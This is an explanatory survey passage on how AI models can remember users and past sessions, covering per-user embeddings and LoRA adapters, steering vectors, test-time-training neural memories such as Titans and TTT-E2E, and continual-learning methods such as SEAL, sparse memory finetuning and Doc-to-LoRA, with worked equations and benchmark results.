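User-LLM beat a model fine-tuned on the same histories as text by up to 16.33 percent and ran up to 78.1 times faster. The tests suited the method, since they involved predicting a user's next film, favorite genre or likely review from structured database entries, a format that coding sessions lack. *PERSOMA* (Hebert, Karatzoglou and colleagues, 2024) instead takes past interactions as free text and compresses them into a soft prompt. They report that it handles long, complex histories better than earlier methods based on text or embeddings.

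*Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization* (Tan, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) notes that recommendation systems already rely mainly on user embeddings, but that these vectors give little insight into what the system has learned about someone. The paper's system, BLUE, uses GRPO to train a language model to write better text profiles, rewarding those that help predict the user's next purchase. Most of the latent-memory comparisons above did not include this kind of trained text memory.

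BLUE and the systems compared with it had to rank the right item in the top ten of 100. After training on clothing purchases, an embedding-based recommender succeeded for 52.6 percent of clothing shoppers and BLUE for 40.6 percent. On books, which neither had trained on, BLUE succeeded for 50.0 percent and the embedding-based recommender for 37.1 percent, so text profiles carried over better to a new subject. When the researchers trained on each subject separately, the best embedding-based system averaged 57.9 percent and BLUE 52.4 percent. BLUE stores its profile as text but still uses embeddings, because it turns the profile and the latest purchases into a vector before ranking.

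### An adapter for each user

A third approach trains a LoRA adapter on one person's history. Researchers usually test it on LaMP, a benchmark in which a model uses a user's past items to predict what that user would choose or write next. Tasks include tagging films, rating products and writing headlines. For writing tasks, ROUGE-1 measures the word overlap between the model's output and what the person wrote.

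Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, call their method One PEFT Per User, or OPPU. They first trained Llama-2 7B on each task with other people's data, then trained an adapter for each of about 100 very active users. The text methods retrieved past items, added a written profile, or did both. These are the best results of each kind:

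| Task | No personalization | Text | Adapter alone | Adapter and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying citations (accuracy) | 0.659 | 0.756 | 0.683 | 0.797 |
| Categorizing news (accuracy) | 0.787 | 0.832 | 0.810 | 0.838 |
| Tagging films (accuracy) | 0.478 | 0.622 | 0.600 | 0.648 |
| Rating products (average error, lower is better) | 0.223 | 0.214 | 0.179 | 0.143 |
| Writing headlines (ROUGE-1) | 0.186 | 0.198 | 0.191 | 0.199 |
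| Writing paper titles (ROUGE-1) | 0.476 | 0.516 | 0.519 | 0.526 |
| Paraphrasing tweets (ROUGE-1) | 0.527 | 0.577 | 0.539 | 0.581 |

Product ratings were the only task on which the adapter alone clearly beat text. A person's sense of what deserves four stars is a habit that is hard to write down. The adapter and text together did best on every task, although their lead over text alone was sometimes tiny.

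Salemi and Zamani (2024), in *Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning...*, found a much weaker effect. On an 11-billion-parameter model, retrieval improved LaMP scores by 14.92 percent on average, adapters by 1.07 percent, and both together by 15.98 percent. The choice of users probably explains part of the disagreement, because Salemi and Zamani found that adapters help more when a user has more data. On the task of writing paper titles, OPPU's users had 443 past items on average, compared with 88 for Salemi and Zamani's users.

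Later methods share most of the adapter among users. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *PLUME*, train one pair of matrices, $A$ and $B$, for everyone and put a small square matrix $c_u$ between them for each user:

$$\Delta W_u = s\,B\,c_u\,A$$

Here $s$ is a fixed scale, and small user-specific corrections complete the adapter. The most compact version has 3.7 million numbers per user, compared with 168 million for the OPPU adapters in the same test. On product reviews from LongLaMP, a benchmark of longer writing tasks, its ROUGE-1 score was 0.437, close to OPPU's 0.442. Retrieval scored 0.339, lower than the 0.388 of a shared adapter with no information about the user. The retrieval version evidently lacked training on the task, so comparing it with the trained adapters is unfair to text.

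*Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) reduces the part trained for each user to eight numbers. Its system, LINEUP, learns 32 shared adapter components from many people. It uses a user's history to select the relevant components and activates four of them for each request. The eight numbers control a further correction to the model's hidden states.

LINEUP beat retrieval and seven other baselines on all six LaMP tasks tested. On film tagging, its accuracy was 0.645, compared with 0.552 for retrieval and 0.619 for OPPU adapters. Most of LINEUP's gain over the unpersonalized model, which scored 0.470, came from its shared components. They raised accuracy to 0.634, and each user's eight-number code added only 0.011. The study did not compare LINEUP with written profiles or with adapters combined with text. OPPU combined with text had reached 0.648 on film tagging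 in its original test, although LINEUP scored higher on all three writing tasks.

### Vectors that steer scores and style

A user vector can also help choose among finished answers. A reward model scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. *LoRe* (2025) learns several such scores from many people's choices and gives each user a set of weights for combining them. As *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) writes the method, the probability that user $u$ prefers one answer to another is

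$$\sigma(\Delta^{\top} V w_u)$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two answers' embeddings, $V$ holds the shared scoring directions and $w_u$ holds the user's weights. Suppose there are two directions, on which the first answer scores higher by 2 and 1. A user with weights of 1 and −0.5 gets a total of 1.5, which $\sigma$ turns into a probability of about 82 percent.

Writing style can be steered without any training. *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering* (2025) runs a model on texts the user wrote and on generic answers to the same prompts, then finds the direction in which the hidden states differ. Adding a multiple of this style vector $s_u$ during generation pushes the output toward the user's style:

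$$h' = h + \alpha s_u$$

where $h$ is a hidden state and $\alpha$ sets the strength. *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (2026) keeps one vector for stable habits and retrieves others to suit the context, since the same person may write differently to a friend and in a code review. *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (2026) builds separate directions for several aspects of style from a short sample, then merges them into one vector.

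A model can score well without using the user's vector. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) tested for this by swapping each user's fitted parameters or history for someone else's. The swap made almost no difference on the datasets tested. For every trained method, including the paper's own, it changed the quality of the chosen answers by at most 0.0008 on ROUGE-L, another measure of word overlap.

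### New users and changing tastes

Training an adapter requires examples, which a new user doesn't have. With only one past item per user, LINEUP's accuracy in categorizing news was 0.806 and OPPU's was 0.793, compared with 0.783 without personalization. Reward vectors need a few dozen ranked pairs of answers, according to *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025). *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) reduces the effort by asking new users about the pairs for which the model's prediction of their preference is least certain.

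A hypernetwork, a network that produces another network's weights, can generate an adapter for each user without per-user training. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) uses one to generate an adapter from a text profile and retrieved history in a single pass. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (Augenstein, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for phones, which have too little memory for fine-tuning. The phone's language model converts eight examples of the user's writing into an embedding, which small networks turn into the adapter's matrices.

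On product reviews, a 1-billion-parameter model scored 34.8 on ROUGE-1 with the larger of two generated adapters. It scored 33.8 with the user's examples in its context window, 33.5 with an adapter fine-tuned on them and 33.4 without personalization. The gain is small, but the adapter reflects the user, since the score fell to 33.1 when the hypernetwork received another person's examples. Augenstein and colleagues caution that the method would work poorly for people whose traits differ greatly from those of the users it was trained on.

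OPPU tested what happens when a user's requests move away from past behavior by keeping only the 100 past items least similar to each request. For writing paper titles, retrieval's score dropped from 0.505 to 0.475, no better than using no history. The adapter's score dropped from 0.519 to 0.493, so it kept some of its advantage over using no history. This is evidence that adapters learn habits that apply to new subjects. The test doesn't cover users who change their minds. If Monday's user comes to like the date library, someone can delete one line from a note, but an adapter needs more training, and most of its old examples still favor the earlier choice. An encoder can reprocess the history with the new events included.

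### Storage for a million users

Storage per user varies greatly among these methods. The table's figures for soft prompts and adapters are examples, because the sizes depend on the model and settings.

| What the system stores for each user | One user | A million users |
|---|---|---|
| Full copy of an 11-billion-parameter model | 45 GB | 45,000 TB |
| LoRA adapter for that model | 55 MB | 55 TB |
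| PLUME's most compact version | 16 MB | 16 TB |
| OPPU adapter in the LINEUP test | 8.4 MB | 8.4 TB |
| Soft prompt of five vectors | 41 KB | 41 GB |
| LINEUP's eight numbers | 16 bytes | 16 MB |

LINEUP also needs about 150 megabytes of shared components, and the 16 bytes don't include the history it uses to select among them. All these methods except the full copy let users share one frozen base model, so a server only has to load each person's small part. But like a saved KV cache, that part works with only one model, so a provider that replaces the model must retrain or regenerate every user's adapter.

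### What a user vector can reveal

An attacker may be able to learn about an adapter's training data even though people can't read the adapter. In a membership inference attack, the attacker tests whether a particular text was part of a model's training data. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) found that LoRA adapters are vulnerable to these attacks, and that comparing the adapted model with the original makes the attacks stronger. Of four defenses, only two reduced the risk while keeping the model useful. One randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and the other leaves certain layers untrained.

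Recovering the training text itself is harder. *Evaluating Memorization in Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* reports that adapters and similar methods leak less than standard fine-tuning, although some designs memorize more than expected. Both studies tested fine-tuning in general, so they don't measure how much an attacker could learn from an adapter trained for one assistant user. An attacker might not need the stored vector. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) examines how an agent's actions can expose what it has learned about someone.

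A small representation prevents some leaks. LINEUP's code has 128 bits, so it could not hold an arbitrary 160-bit hash like Monday's commit hash. An attacker could still use it to infer a trait by comparing it with the codes of people whose traits are known. A full adapter has millions of numbers, so its size offers no such protection.

### Use in assistants

None of these papers reports that a large assistant stores a learned vector or adapter for each user. The Google hypernetwork comes closest to a product, because Android's platform for on-device models already supports LoRA adapters, but Augenstein and colleagues describe privacy-protected training on real users' data as a step toward production. Claude's documented memory is plain text.

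## The case for a neural memory that trains during use

A neural memory is a small network that changes while the model reads, and the model can later query it for what the text contained. A user's adapter, by contrast, changes only when someone runs a training job.

Supporters see a weakness in both of the usual ways to handle a long text. With full attention, each new token takes more computation than the last. A recurrent model updates a fixed-size state token by token, as most of Kimi Linear's layers do, so the computation per token stays constant. But Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025) argue in *Titans* that this approach is contradictory, because recurrent models are most attractive for very long texts, which a single vector or matrix can't hold well. They propose using a small network with several layers as the state and training it on the text as the model reads.

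*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal et al., 2025) traces the idea of a memory that trains during use to 1980s research on fast weights, which adapt quickly to recent data while the rest of a network learns slowly. Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1992 work on networks that program other networks' fast weights inspired many modern recurrent layers. In 2024, Yu Sun and colleagues built layers that replace attention with a small network trained on the text it reads. According to *Select-TTT* (2026), researchers have since added weight updates during use to already trained language models.

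### How Titans writes to its memory

Titans, a Google design, computes a key, a value and a query from each token's vector, as attention does. But it doesn't store the pairs in a list. It trains a memory network $M$ to return the value when it receives the key, using the loss

$$\ell(M_{t-1};x_t)=\lVert M_{t-1}(k_t)-v_t\rVert_2^2$$

where $x_t$ is the vector of token $t$, and $k_t$ and $v_t$ are its key and value. The gradient of this loss shows how to correct the memory. Behrouz and colleagues call it "surprise", because people tend to remember events that violate their expectations. A pair that the memory already predicts well barely changes it, while a badly predicted pair changes it a lot.

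The key and the value come from the same token, so the loss behind this kind of surprise measures only whether the memory has learned that pairing, not how hard the token is to guess from the preceding words. A commit hash is unpredictable as text, but its individual pieces could still cause little surprise if similar ones appeared earlier.

The full update has two steps:

$$S_t=\eta_t S_{t-1}-\theta_t\,g_t$$

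$$M_t=(1-\alpha_t)M_{t-1}+S_t$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss for token $t$, $\theta_t$ sets the size of the correction, $\eta_t$ sets how much of the previous update carries over, and $\alpha_t$ sets how much of the old memory to erase. The model computes $\theta_t$, $\eta_t$ and $\alpha_t$ from the current token. When the topic changes, it can set $\eta_t$ near 0 to drop the earlier surprise. Setting $\alpha_t$ to 1 erases the old memory completely.

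Behrouz and colleagues added the carried-over term, called momentum, because the gradient can become tiny after a few surprising tokens, so the memory might miss important text that follows. They compare momentum to the way a shock holds a person's attention for some time, but it only repeats the earlier update and doesn't directly enlarge the corrections for later tokens.

Even a small $\alpha_t$ erases old material over many tokens. If the memory is a single matrix and $\alpha_t$ is always 0.001, about 13.5 percent of what the first token wrote remains after Monday's 2,000-token session, and practically nothing remains after 132,000 tokens. The model can keep $\alpha_t$ at 0 to preserve old material, but new pairs must then share limited space with everything before them.

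Before deployment, ordinary training sets the matrices that produce keys, values and queries, along with the parts that compute $\eta_t$, $\theta_t$ and $\alpha_t$. During use, further training changes only the weights of $M$. To read from the memory, the model passes a query through $M$ without changing those weights.

### Why similar keys interfere

The simplest memory is one matrix, which returns $Mk$ for a key $k$. Without momentum or forgetting, and with $\theta = 0.5$, the gradient $2(Mk-v)k^{\top}$ gives the update

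$$M_t = M_{t-1} + (v_t - M_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{\top}$$

A memory that starts at $M_0 = 0$ and stores $v_1$ under the key $k_1 = (1, 0)$ becomes $M_1 = v_1k_1^{\top}$. Querying it with $k_1$ returns exactly $v_1$.

Now store $v_2$ under $k_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. Both keys have length 1, and their dot product is 0.6, so they are fairly similar. Before this second write, the memory returns $0.6v_1$ for $k_2$, and the update corrects the difference:

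$$M_2 = v_1k_1^{\top} + (v_2-0.6v_1)\,k_2^{\top}$$

For the two keys, the memory now returns

$$M_2k_2 = 0.6v_1 + (v_2 - 0.6v_1) = v_2$$

$$M_2k_1 = v_1 + 0.6(v_2-0.6v_1) = 0.64v_1 + 0.6v_2$$

The memory returns the newer value exactly but the older one mixed with it. If $v_1$ held part of the current release's hash and $v_2$ part of another's, a query for the current release would return a blend of the two. Attention also blends values when keys are similar, but its cache still holds $v_1$ intact, and a sharper query could retrieve it. Zahn and Chana blame interference for the poor recall they saw in a small Titans memory.

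Processing text in parallel makes the problem worse. Titans divides the text into chunks and computes all the gradients in a chunk from the memory as it stood at the start of the chunk. If both pairs fall in the same chunk, the memory returns $v_1 + 0.6v_2$ for $k_1$ and $0.6v_1 + v_2$ for $k_2$, so each result includes part of the other value. Linear attention, an older recurrent design that adds up the pairs, gives the same result.

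A matrix with two columns can store both pairs in this example because the keys point in different directions. Going back to correct the first pair would disturb the second, but the new error would be only 0.6 times as large as the old one. After ten alternating corrections, the error would be less than 1 percent of the original. The damage therefore comes from training on each pair only once.

Repetition can't help once there are more pairs than the matrix can store. *ATLAS* (Behrouz, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that the number of pairs with independent keys that a matrix can store exactly grows only in proportion to the length of a key. With keys of 128 numbers, the limit is 128 pairs, far fewer than the 2,000 tokens in Monday's session. A network with two or more layers can hold more, which is one reason Titans uses such a network.

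### Joining the memory to attention

Titans uses attention for recent text, where attention is most accurate, and the neural memory for older text. It also places learned vectors, which Behrouz and colleagues call "persistent memory", at the start of the input. Despite the name, these vectors hold general knowledge about the task from training and store nothing from a user's sessions.

The paper describes three ways to combine the parts:

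- **Memory as a context.** The model splits the text into segments. It uses each segment to query the memory and places the retrieved vectors in front of the segment. Attention reads both, so it can ignore retrieved material that doesn't help. Its output then updates the memory, which means that attention also filters what the memory stores.
- **Memory as a gate.** Two branches process the same text. One uses sliding-window attention, in which each token attends only to a limited number of recent tokens, and the other uses the neural memory. A learned gate combines their outputs.
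- **Memory as a layer.** The text passes through the memory and then through sliding-window attention. Many earlier hybrid models have this arrangement, but the two parts can't process the text side by side, so each limits the other.

The first arrangement is closest to how an agent uses notes. The model looks up older material that seems relevant and reads it together with the current text, except that the material comes as vectors.

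### MIRAS and ATLAS

*It's All Connected* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) presents MIRAS, a framework that describes Titans and many other designs by four choices: the structure of the memory, the loss it minimizes, how it retains its old state, and the algorithm that updates it.

| Design | Structure | Loss | Retention | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | Growing list of keys and values | Squared error | Keeps every pair | Adds each pair to the list |
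| Linear attention | Matrix | Dot product | No forgetting | Gradient descent |
| DeltaNet | Matrix | Squared error | No forgetting | Gradient descent |
| TTT-MLP | Two-layer network | Squared error | No forgetting | Gradient descent |
| Titans | Network with one or more layers | Squared error | Shrinks old weights | Gradient descent with momentum |
| Yaad | Two-layer network | Huber loss | Shrinks old weights | Gradient descent |

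Attention fits into the table because, for each query, it computes a new weighted average from the stored pairs, and that average also solves a squared-error problem.

MIRAS treats each update as a compromise between learning the new pair and staying close to the old weights:

$$W_t=\arg\min_W\;\tilde{\ell}_t(W;k_t,v_t)+\text{Ret}_t(W,W_{t-1})$$

Here $W$ is the memory's weights, $\tilde{\ell}_t$ approximates the loss on the new pair, and $\text{Ret}_t$ is a penalty for moving away from the old state. A designer can change either term. Yaad, one of three new models in the paper, changes the loss. With squared error, a pair with a very large error causes a very large update. Yaad uses squared error up to a threshold and limits the effect of larger errors, so a line of garbled command output would do less damage to the rest of the memory. The limit could also weaken the first write of something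 unusual but important. Of the other two models, Moneta changes the powers used in the loss and the penalty, and Memora keeps the weights positive with a fixed total.

ATLAS deals more directly with the interference in the worked example. Its Omega rule trains the memory on a window of the last $c$ tokens at every step:

$$\min_M\sum_{i=t-c+1}^{t}\gamma_i^{(t)}\,\lVert M(\phi(k_i))-v_i\rVert_2^2$$

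The memory can therefore keep correcting $v_1$ after it has stored $v_2$, as long as both pairs are still in the window. The model sets each $\gamma_i^{(t)}$ between 0 and 1, which lets it leave out irrelevant tokens. The memory stops correcting pairs once they leave the window, so this helps little with text the agent read thousands of tokens ago.

The function $\phi$ expands each key by adding products of its entries, which makes similar keys easier to tell apart. In the worked example, suitably scaled products of two entries would reduce the overlap between the keys from 0.6 to 0.36. The memory would then return $0.87v_1 + 0.36v_2$ for $k_1$, much closer to $v_1$. A key of 128 numbers expands to 8,385 when $\phi$ includes all products of up to two entries. A matrix memory could then hold up to 8,385 independent pairs, but the matrix would be about 66 times as large.

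ATLAS also replaces ordinary gradient descent with Muon, an optimizer that approximately accounts for how the gradient changes with the weights. Behrouz and colleagues argue that this helps the memory avoid poor solutions.

### Nested Learning and Hope

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares current language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep old memories but can't form lasting new ones. In a transformer, the attention state changes with every token, while the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and store much of the model's knowledge, never change after training. The paper proposes adding networks that update at various speeds between these extremes.

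Their continuum memory system replaces each feed-forward layer with a chain of such networks. Block $\ell$ collects gradients for $C^{(\ell)}$ tokens and then updates its weights once. If one block updated every 500 tokens and another every 2,000, Monday's session would update the faster block four times and the slower block once. The faster block adapts sooner, but later text also overwrites it sooner. The slower block may still hold what the faster one has lost. In some versions the faster block can partly recover it, because training links the blocks' starting weights.

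Hope, the model built on these ideas, combines this chain of feed-forward blocks with a version of Titans that modifies itself. In the original Titans, the matrices that produce keys and values stay fixed during use. In Hope, small memories that update as the model reads produce the keys, the values, the size of each correction and the rate of forgetting. Each memory also generates its own training targets. The self-modifying Titans has a more complex learning rule than the feed-forward chain but much less capacity.

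A developer could add the continuum memory system to an existing model by using the model's trained feed-forward layers as the starting weights for the memory blocks. Behrouz and colleagues did this with Llama 3 models and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. This makes the approach more practical for agents, because training a leading model from scratch is very expensive.

### Training on the next token

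Tandon and colleagues take a simpler approach in TTT-E2E. They drop the key-value loss and train on $\ell_t$, the model's ordinary loss for predicting token $t$ from earlier text. After each batch of tokens, the model updates some of its weights:

$$W_i=W_{i-1}-\eta\,\bar{g}_i$$

Here $\bar{g}_i$ is the gradient of $\ell_t$ averaged over the tokens in batch $i$, and $\eta$ is a fixed step size. A batch contains about 1,000 tokens, and sliding-window attention covers the last 8,000, so the model can still attend to text that hasn't yet been used to update the weights. Only feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the model change. Each block that changes also has a second, frozen feed-forward layer, which protects what the model learned before deployment.

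Ordinary training optimizes weights to predict well without further updates, and such weights may not improve much from a few training steps on new text. Tandon and colleagues therefore train the starting weights to improve when updated during use. They run each training text through the model as if it were in use, updating the weights after every batch, and then adjust the starting weights to reduce the average loss over the text. In a small experiment without attention layers, test-time training barely helped a model with ordinary starting weights, but a model with the specially trained weights did almost as well as one with full attention.

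This preparation requires gradients of gradients, which made training on 8,000-token texts 3.4 times slower than for a standard transformer. But the change of loss seems worthwhile. On a 760-million-parameter model, replacing the key-value loss with next-token prediction reduced the average loss from 2.819 to 2.806. A model with sliding-window attention alone had an average loss of 2.827.

TTT-E2E is meant to retain useful intuition from what it reads, not every detail. Tandon and colleagues compare it to a person who has forgotten the first word of an old lecture but still uses the intuition they gained from it. The user's dislike of the date library and the reason for rejecting the login design are more like that intuition than a commit hash is. But Tandon and colleagues tested the method on web text and books, so it is unknown whether it would preserve such lessons for an agent.

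### From one text to many sessions

As published, none of these designs would retain what it learned from one session to the next. *Titans + MIRAS* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni, 2025) presents the work as long-term memory for AI, but *Nested Learning* acknowledges that knowledge acquired through test-time training is lost when the current context ends. The newer design in *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026) also resets its fast weights to their learned starting values between texts.

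A developer could save the weights at the end of a session, but resuming a Titans model exactly where it stopped also requires the memory's momentum term $S_t$ and the attention window's KV cache. *Hibana* (2026), a system for running agents on personal devices, restores a session on models that mix attention and recurrent layers by loading the KV cache and a snapshot of every recurrent state from the same token position. With TTT-E2E, Monday's 2,000 tokens would trigger at most two updates, and anything after the last update would exist only in the attention window.

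Each user would need a separate state. The 760-million-parameter TTT-E2E model updates 88 million numbers, which take up 176 megabytes at 2 bytes each, or 176 terabytes for a million users. *M²AdaptVLA* (2026), a robot-control model, stores its fast weights as a difference from shared starting values:

$$F_t = F_\star + D_t$$

An assistant could similarly keep one copy of $F_\star$ for everyone and a separate $D_t$ for each user. The difference $D_t$ has as many numbers as the full state, so this saves space only if the system can compress $D_t$. Like a saved KV cache, $D_t$ would work with only one version of the model.

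Servers normally process many users' requests together, which works because all the requests use the same weights. If each user's weights change during the conversation, careless grouping could write one person's text into another person's memory. *RW-TTT* (Yang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by labeling each user's weights with their owner and a version number. The system groups reads separately from writes, then saves each new version only to its owner. With eight streams on one graphics processor, a 4-billion-parameter model produced 275 tokens per second in total, compared with 30 when the server handled the streams one at a time. The tests covered running requests but not storage between sessions.

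Their system can also return to an earlier version if a write fails. An agent could use the same mechanism to undo its latest update after reading a malicious web page. An older mistake is harder to remove because later updates build on it. In the worked example, suppose $v_1$ turns out to be wrong. Subtracting the original write, $v_1k_1^{\top}$, from $M_2$ leaves a memory that returns $v_2 - 0.6v_1$ for $k_2$ instead of $v_2$, because the second write had compensated for the first.

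A clean repair would restore the state from before the mistake and have the model reread everything since, except the bad text. During training, M²AdaptVLA similarly saves the state before a write, along with the original camera images, so that it can recompute the write. To make this kind of repair, an assistant would have to keep the text of past sessions and old copies of the memory. Saving one 176-megabyte copy a day would take up about 64 gigabytes per user in a year.

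Long use raises a further problem, because these memories are trained for texts of limited length. The longest texts in the TTT-E2E experiments had 128,000 tokens. An assistant that reads 30,000 tokens a day would pass that length on its fifth day, and Tandon and colleagues did not test what happens to the weights after that.

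## The case for learning in the model's weights

The neural memories described so far lose what they learned when a text ends, unless a developer saves their state. Supporters of continual learning want experience to change the model permanently. They see notes as a workaround for a model that can't learn. They think repairing a hundred failed builds should make an agent better at repairing builds, as well as adding to its notes.

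*What is agent memory?* (Downes, 2026) contrasts language models with people, whose brains never stop adjusting, and says of human memory, "The model is the memory." *vSFT* (2026), a paper on agents that learn from verbal feedback, similarly attributes human improvement to changes in neural connections rather than to an ever-growing context. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) calls today's models "powerful but static", and *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi et al., 2026) describes learning throughout a model's life as a "critical, unresolved challenge".

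Downes points out that people also rely on sticky notes and textbooks, so the comparison with people supports keeping notes as well. Downes adds that training currently takes too much energy and computing power to run all the time. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) make a more persuasive argument, based on skill, in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*. They accept that searching stored text is the natural way to supply facts today. But it is hard to look up how to reason or write good code, so they want models to learn from mistakes and feedback by updating their weights.

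### Catastrophic forgetting

The main obstacle is that the same weights serve many tasks. Let $g_{\text{new}}$ be the gradient of the loss on some new text and $g_{\text{old}}$ the gradient of the loss on an old task. A small training step of size $\eta$ on the new text changes the old loss by about

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\; g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_{\text{new}}$$

In a model with two weights, where $g_{\text{new}} = (1, 2)$, $g_{\text{old}} = (1, -3)$ and $\eta = 0.01$, a gradient step on the new material lowers the new loss by about 0.05 and raises the old loss by the same amount. Ordinary training mixes many kinds of text, so later steps can repair this damage, but it builds up when the model trains only on new material.

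Lin and colleagues taught a 1.3-billion-parameter model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of general-knowledge questions. Its F1 score fell by 89 percent after full fine-tuning and by 71 percent with LoRA. The starting score appears to have been only about 0.14 out of 1, so the absolute drops would be small.

LoRA causes forgetting because the adapter affects the calculation for every token. Removing the adapter would restore the model's old answers, but the model would lose the new facts.

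Several older methods reduce forgetting. Replay mixes old examples into the training data and works well, but the amount to replay grows with the model's experience. Elastic weight consolidation penalizes changes to weights that matter for earlier tasks. A developer can also add a new adapter for each task, although each one has little capacity.

### Why one document teaches little

Training a model on a single document tends to teach it the document's wording more than its implications. The usual loss rewards the model for predicting those exact words in order, but not for stating the same fact differently or working out what follows from it.

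Suppose a team explains on Monday why it rejected keeping login data in working memory, and a developer trains a model on that explanation. The model becomes more likely to continue the explanation correctly. But the training may not affect its response to Thursday's proposal about upload progress, because the proposal uses different words.

Zweiger and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B and passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark. Without seeing the passages, the model answered 32.7 percent of the questions correctly. Fine-tuning it on the relevant passage raised this to only 33.5 percent. The first cartridges had a similar problem.

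### Training data that the model writes

The usual remedy is to train on many restatements of the material. SEAL, the method that Zweiger and colleagues propose, teaches a model to write them:

1. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", which in the tests on facts is a list of the passage's implications.
2. The software fine-tunes a LoRA adapter on the self-edit.
3. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
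4. The software repeats this for five self-edits on each of 50 passages. It keeps the self-edit that led to the best answers for each passage, then fine-tunes the model to write more like those.

After two rounds, accuracy reached 47.0 percent, compared with 39.7 percent using implications from the untrained model and 46.3 percent using implications from GPT-4.1, a much larger model. When the model learned 200 passages in a single run, SEAL scored 43.8 percent.

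The prompt mattered as much as the training. Before any SEAL training, prompting the model to rewrite each passage in a few different ways gave 49.4 percent accuracy, and two rounds of SEAL raised that to 55.6 percent. Putting the passage in the context window would still work better. Zweiger and colleagues chose SQuAD partly because the model can reliably answer questions about such passages when they are in context.

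For the rejected design, a good self-edit might include the statement that upload progress shouldn't be in working memory either. SEAL helps less with the commit hash, which has no implications to write out.

Zweiger and colleagues also updated the model on eight passages, one after another. Accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined but didn't collapse. The experiment measured accuracy only on the passages, so it doesn't show how much general ability the model lost.

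SEAL takes a lot of compute to train. One round required 750 fine-tuning runs, which took about six hours on two H100 processors. It also needs questions with known answers for every training passage, which an agent's sessions don't provide. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while the passage is still in its context.

### Changing only a few memory slots

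Lin and colleagues instead limit which weights can change. They replaced one of their model's 22 feed-forward layers with a memory layer, a table of a million slots. Each slot has a key and a value, as in attention, but both are trained weights. For each token, each of the layer's four heads uses only the 32 slots whose keys match best.

Some slots help with grammar or other general tasks, so changing every slot that a new fact activates would still cause forgetting. The method therefore gives each slot $i$ a score:

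$$\text{score}(i)=\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)}\cdot\log\frac{|B|+1}{n_i+1}$$

Here $c(i)$ is the number of times the new text uses slot $i$, $|B|$ is the number of batches in a sample of general text, and $n_i$ is the number of those batches that use the slot. Lin and colleagues used 1,000 batches. A slot that accounts for 1 percent of the new text's lookups scores about 0.069 if none of the general batches use it, and 0 if all of them do.

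Training then changes only the values in the highest-scoring slots. For trivia facts, 500 slots (about 0.05 percent of the table) were enough. Lin and colleagues also filled each training batch with paraphrases of the same fact, so this method needs them too.

With the sparse method, the model learned the 1,000 facts at least as well as with full fine-tuning or LoRA, and its NaturalQuestions score fell by only 11 percent. Part of the difference in forgetting comes from the training settings. With plain gradient descent, which the sparse method used, one LoRA setup lost only about a third of its NaturalQuestions score. But it learned fewer of the facts, with an F1 score of 0.58 compared with over 0.7 for the sparse method.

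The model in these tests had its memory layer from the start of training. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to already trained models. It reports that this method produced fast learning with minimal forgetting, whereas full fine-tuning produced little learning and badly damaged performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

Any kind of fine-tuning would struggle to learn from a single message about the date library. Lin and colleagues cite learning a preference from one message as a case where the training data is so narrow that repeated updates can damage the model's general abilities. They tested their method on facts and leave skills such as coding to later work.

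### Producing an adapter in one pass

SEAL and sparse fine-tuning both run gradient descent on every new document. Sakana AI's Doc-to-LoRA avoids this with a hypernetwork. *Instant LLM Updates with Doc-to-LoRA and Text-to-LoRA* explains that the hypernetwork is trained once and then produces adapters on demand.

*Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) first runs the document through the frozen model and collects the hidden states at each layer. Eight learned queries in the hypernetwork attend to a layer's hidden states and produce eight vectors. Each vector becomes one row of the LoRA matrix $A$ and one column of $B$, which gives an adapter of rank 8. For a long document, the hypernetwork processes each part separately and joins the results, so the adapter grows with the document.

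Training adjusts the hypernetwork's own weights $\phi$ to minimize

$$D_{\text{KL}}\left(p_\theta(y\mid x,c)\;\Vert\;p_{\theta+H_\phi(c)}(y\mid x)\right)$$

averaged over many documents and questions. Here $c$ is the document, $x$ is a question, $y$ is the response, $\theta$ is the frozen model's weights and $H_\phi(c)$ is the generated adapter. As in self-study for cartridges, the aim is for the model to answer as it would with the document in its context window, but self-study has to start again for each text.

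With Doc-to-LoRA, Gemma 2 2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, reached 82.5 percent of the SQuAD score it got by reading the passages. On a sample of 100 questions, the model reached 87 percent, and each update took less than a tenth of a second. Training a separate adapter on 100 generated questions took over ten minutes and reached 65 percent. Charakorn and colleagues expect that the slower method would probably overtake theirs with hundreds or thousands of generated questions.

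Doc-to-LoRA did worse on long documents. On three sets of questions about them, it reached 86, 53 and 48 percent of the score the model got by reading the text, which the researchers shortened where necessary. Mistral 7B did about as well with no document as with an adapter made from a long one, and the researchers don't explain why.

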